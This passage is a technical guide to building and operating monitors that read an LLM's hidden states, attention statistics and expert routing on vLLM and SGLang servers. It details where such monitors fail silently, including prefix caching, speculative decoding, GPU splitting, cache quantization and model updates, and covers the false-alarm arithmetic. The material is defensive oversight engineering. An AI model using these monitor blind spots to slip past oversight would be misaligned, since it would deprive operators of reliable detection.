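An operator should first decide which failure to detect, because the signals aren't interchangeable. A probe on hidden states can flag a hallucinated answer, but showing which email led an agent to make a payment takes a deletion test. Detecting that a model is about to obey an injected command requires either measuring the model's attention to the original instruction or using a probe trained on successful attacks.

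The types of layers in a model limit which monitors can be used. A modified kernel can compute attention statistics for every layer of a transformer, but only for the attention layers of a hybrid. For a model with only recurrent layers, the operator has to rely on hidden states, recurrent states and gates, output probabilities and deletion tests.

How long a monitor can take depends on what a bad output can do. A chatbot's user reads each word almost as soon as the model writes it, so only a monitor that keeps up with the model can cut off a bad sentence. An agent's payment can wait a few seconds because the agent finishes writing the request before any program carries it out, and an audit can run overnight.

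### Four places for a monitor

| Placement | What it observes | What it misses | Earliest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics in the live kernel | sums or selected cells of the attention weights the model used | recurrent layers, and any statistic the kernel doesn't compute | during the answer |
| Tap on hidden states | each token's vector at chosen layers, in any architecture | which earlier text produced the vector | during the answer |
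| Replay of selected transcripts | nearly any signal, including full maps and deletion tests | the exact numbers of the original run | after the answer or tool call |
| Proxy model | the text, and the proxy's own response to it | everything inside the generator | after the answer or tool call |

The live kernel is the most faithful source of attention statistics, but it is the hardest to build because someone has to write and maintain a kernel for each kind of attention layer. A tap is simpler and also works on recurrent layers.

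A transcript saved for replay should include token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens, and not only text. A model may have written "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer turns the same word into one, so a replay from text would process a different sequence. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0*, a serving system that runs on top of vLLM or SGLang, avoids this by returning raw token IDs. It also returns their log-probabilities, which the operator can compare with those from the replay. If they clearly differ, the replay hasn't reproduced the original run.

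Replaying only the last part of a long conversation is harder in a hybrid model. The operator can cut a KV cache back to an earlier token, but Cai and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore the recurrent state at that token. The replay has to start from the beginning or from a saved copy of the state.

A proxy gives two identical transcripts the same score, however the generator produced them. If an assistant reports that a payment went through, the proxy can't detect whether the assistant used the bank's confirmation or ignored it and guessed. It also misses any reasoning that a provider hides. But the tests with Qwen3 proxies showed that a proxy can detect many hallucinations, and it is the only one of the four placements available to a customer who uses the model through an ordinary API.

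### What vLLM and SGLang export

Neither server returns attention weights, but both now export hidden states and expert choices. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* saves the hidden states of chosen layers to a file for each request. By default, it saves them only for the prompt, so an operator who wants to detect hallucinations has to request them for the answer as well. The operator must also turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that other requests can run in between.

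The export reuses vLLM's support for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that some draft models need the large model's hidden states, so vLLM already had a way to pass them on. The export adds a fake draft model that only stores the hidden states it receives. Speculative decoding can make generation two to five times as fast, but an operator probably has to give it up to use the export, because the fake draft model occupies the setting where a real one would go. Since the monitor reads the hidden states from a file, the export is better suited to audits than to stopping an answer partway.

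Along with a response, SGLang can return hidden states, the experts selected in each layer, and the positions chosen by a sparse-attention indexer. It also accepts forward hooks, functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model runs. An operator could use a hook to run a probe that scores each token during generation.

For MoE models, vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes an export of the experts' ID numbers that reduced throughput by about 2% in a test. The export doesn't include the router's weights, so a monitor can count how often each expert ran but can't calculate router entropy. The data arrive only when the request finishes.

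Researchers who need more data than vLLM's export provides can use a capture tool called DMI. In Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, DMI recorded about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's export on Qwen3-4B, including queries, keys and values during both prefill and decoding. DMI can't read attention weights from a fused kernel either, but a monitor could recompute any row of them from the saved queries and keys.

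### Serving features that break monitors

A monitor that works on a researcher's machine can fail on a production server without producing an error. An operator can find such faults by first running a fixed set of transcripts in the simplest setup available, with one request at a time, an empty cache, and no speculative decoding or quantization. The operator then switches on one feature at a time and compares the monitor's readings token by token. All runs must process the same tokens. According to the September 2026 release notes for vLLM v0.29.0, the server can now replay decoding from a given list of token IDs.

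Cached prompts cause some of the most obvious faults, because the server computes no new hidden states for the part of the prompt it reuses. Dutch-voyage (2025), in *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, proposed a repair for SGLang, but a tester found that repeating a request several times still reduced the returned prompt states to a single row. In the earlier four-token example, a probe that averages over all the tokens gives a probability of 0.32, but it gives 0.12 if it receives only the last token. Sending every test prompt twice, first with an empty cache, catches this fault, because the number of rows and the score should stay the same.

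In a hybrid, the same test should also compare the recurrent states. Yu and colleagues' compression system fills missing parts of a reused state with zeros by default, but it can recompute them from the most recent tokens instead. The recomputed parts are still approximate, so the readings can change after a cache hit with either setting.

Speculative decoding produces readings for text that never appears in the answer. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts two, the pass still computes a row of hidden states for each rejected token. A monitor that adds every row to a running total will include these, and its later rows will no longer line up with the answer. This fault can be detected because there are more rows than tokens. vLLM's routing export removes the surplus rows, and v0.29.0 can report how many proposed tokens each request accepted. A good test deliberately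 uses a poor draft model, so that the large model rejects many tokens, and compares the monitor's scores with those from a run without speculation.

Splitting a model across GPUs can hide part of the signal. If a server divides the 96 heads of a Kimi K3 attention layer among eight GPUs, a monitor on one GPU can read only 12. A classifier may then receive too few features, or the right number in the wrong order. The operator can detect either error by comparing each head's statistics with those from an unsplit run, using a smaller model if the full one doesn't fit on a single GPU.

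Some servers also split the keys of one conversation across GPUs. In the earlier row with scores 2, 0, 3 and 1, suppose the two prompt keys are on one GPU and the two answer keys are on another. Each GPU computes a softmax over only its own keys, so the weights on the first are 0.88 and 0.12, as if all the attention fell on the prompt. The first GPU's LSE is 2.127 and the whole row's is 3.440, so the correct prompt mass is exp(2.127 − 3.440) = 0.269. As a check, the corrected weights from all GPUs should sum to one.

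vLLM checks the number of rows it receives for expert choices against the known layouts and stops with an error if none fits. Other monitors would benefit from a similar check, since a wrong reading can look like a normal one.

Quantizing the cache shifts every reading slightly. SGLang can store keys and values in 8 or 4 bits, and according to its documentation, accuracy may suffer if the operator doesn't supply scaling factors for an 8-bit cache. If rounding lowered the third score in the example from 3 to 2.8, the prompt mass would rise from 0.269 to 0.304. The usual sign of this fault is that the alarm rate changes after the settings do. To test for it, the operator should score the same labelled transcripts with both cache formats and compare alarm rates at the threshold rather than AUROC, which can stay the same when all the scores move together.

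SGLang can also store cached recurrent states in 8 bits. In that case, only requests that reuse a prefix get rounded states, so a test without cache hits would miss the problem.

Different kernels round differently, but the study of 768 probes described earlier found no harmful effect from rounding on an unchanged prompt. Larger differences usually have another cause. For example, vLLM can export the last layer's hidden states, but without the normalization that the model applies before predicting a token. Suppose a probe was trained on normalized vectors and the raw ones are ten times as long. The probability in the earlier linear probe example would then rise from 0.60 to 0.9998. Comparing the average length of the vectors in each layer would reveal the mistake.

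v0.29.0 also repaired a fault in how vLLM merged LSEs from FlashInfer, which had made the model's output scores diverge when it reused a cached prompt. A monitor that computes attention weights from the LSE could have inherited that error. Both servers have a mode in which results don't depend on which other requests share the batch. If a monitor's score still changes with the batch in this mode, the cause is probably a bug. An SGLang user reported one in 2025, in which the hidden states of several requests ended up attached to the wrong answers. Sending very different prompts together, then one at a time, would catch it.

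Two further faults are easy to miss. To save time, servers record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, and an earlier version of vLLM's routing export could return stale data during these replays. A sign of this fault is that readings stay the same while the text changes. The second fault occurred when a busy server paused a request and later resumed it, because an earlier version of the export lost the routing collected before the pause and returned an empty result. The current version stores expert IDs by their position in the KV cache, which can preserve them when a request is paused or a prompt is cached, although the store can take up several gigabytes. An operator should overload a test server until it pauses requests, and count any missing score as a monitor failure.

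### Storage and false alarms

The kernels of Volodichev and colleagues produce 22.5 KiB of statistics per answer token for Qwen3-8B. A million responses of 1,000 tokens contain a billion tokens, so keeping everything takes 22.5 × 1,024 × 10⁹ bytes, or about 23 TB. Other records differ greatly in size:

| Record | Per token | A million responses |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | 4 bytes | 4 GB |
| Expert IDs, 40 layers with 22 experts per token | 1.8 KB | 1.8 TB |
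| Attention statistics, Qwen3-8B | 22.5 KiB | 23 TB |
| Hidden states from four layers, Qwen3-8B | 32 KiB | 33 TB |

Including prompts would increase the storage needed in every row. Token IDs take so little space that an operator can keep them for every response and recompute the rest by replay when needed. The full statistics are worth storing for flagged responses and a small random sample.

False alarms limit a monitor more than storage does. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of a million responses:

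| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad responses | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 good responses | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. A person reviewing them would see about 111 false alarms for each real one.

The monitor is still useful as a first filter because it reduces the number of responses needing a closer look by 99%. If a second check with the same error rates examined only the flagged responses, it would flag 81 of the bad ones and about 100 of the good ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but monitors that use similar signals will often be wrong about the same text. A replay with a different kind of signal is therefore a better second check than another probe on the same layer.

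The filter also makes slow methods practical. AgentWatcher, the injection detector described earlier, takes 8.2 seconds per check on an A100. One A100 would need about 23 hours to check the flagged responses and 95 days to check all of them.

With a single monitor, half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.009%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that, an operator would need about 33,000 harmless test responses, even if none of them caused a false alarm. These responses should come from ordinary traffic, because harmless examples in a benchmark may be easier or harder than what users send.

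Missed cases are even harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 responses that the monitor passed would contain only 0.1 bad ones on average. The operator therefore has to insert known bad cases into the test traffic and count how many the monitor finds.

### Refitting after a model change

A monitor is fitted to one set of weights, so a new model requires a new fit. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and those of K3.1 Pro on November 4, according to Raschka. An operator who spent the first month collecting labels and testing a monitor for K3 could then have used it for about 70 days before K3.1 Pro came out.

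Switching to sparse attention changes attention statistics even when the queries and keys stay the same. In the earlier example, keeping two of four tokens lowered a row's entropy from 0.95 to 0.58. A rule that flagged entropy below 0.7 would have passed the row in K3 and flagged it in K3.1 Pro. A single row with no weight on an instruction also doesn't mean that the model has lost it, because a token that the indexer leaves out of one row remains available for the next. After the switch, the operator has to select the heads again, retrain the classifier and set a new threshold.

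Monitors that don't use attention need refitting too. K3.1 Pro has as many layers as K3, and most are of the same kind, so a probe made for K3 might load and run without an error. But the weights may differ, and a direction that indicated a hallucination in K3 may indicate something else in K3.1 Pro. Monitors that rely on expert numbers carry the same risk, because expert 17 may have a different function in the new model.

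Old labelled transcripts help with refitting. The operator can run them through the new model to get new hidden states, but the old model wrote the answers, and the new one may make different mistakes. A final test therefore needs fresh answers from the new model, with fresh labels. In the meantime, the operator can use a proxy because its own weights haven't changed, although its threshold also needs checking against the new answers.

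The operator should run the same fault tests after a server upgrade, even when the model stays the same. vLLM v0.29.0, for example, contained 594 code changes and made all models run by default on a new version of the component that executes them. If the fixed transcripts give the same readings as before, the operator can keep the monitor. Otherwise, the operator should find the cause before refitting, since a classifier trained on faulty readings would fail again once someone repaired the server.
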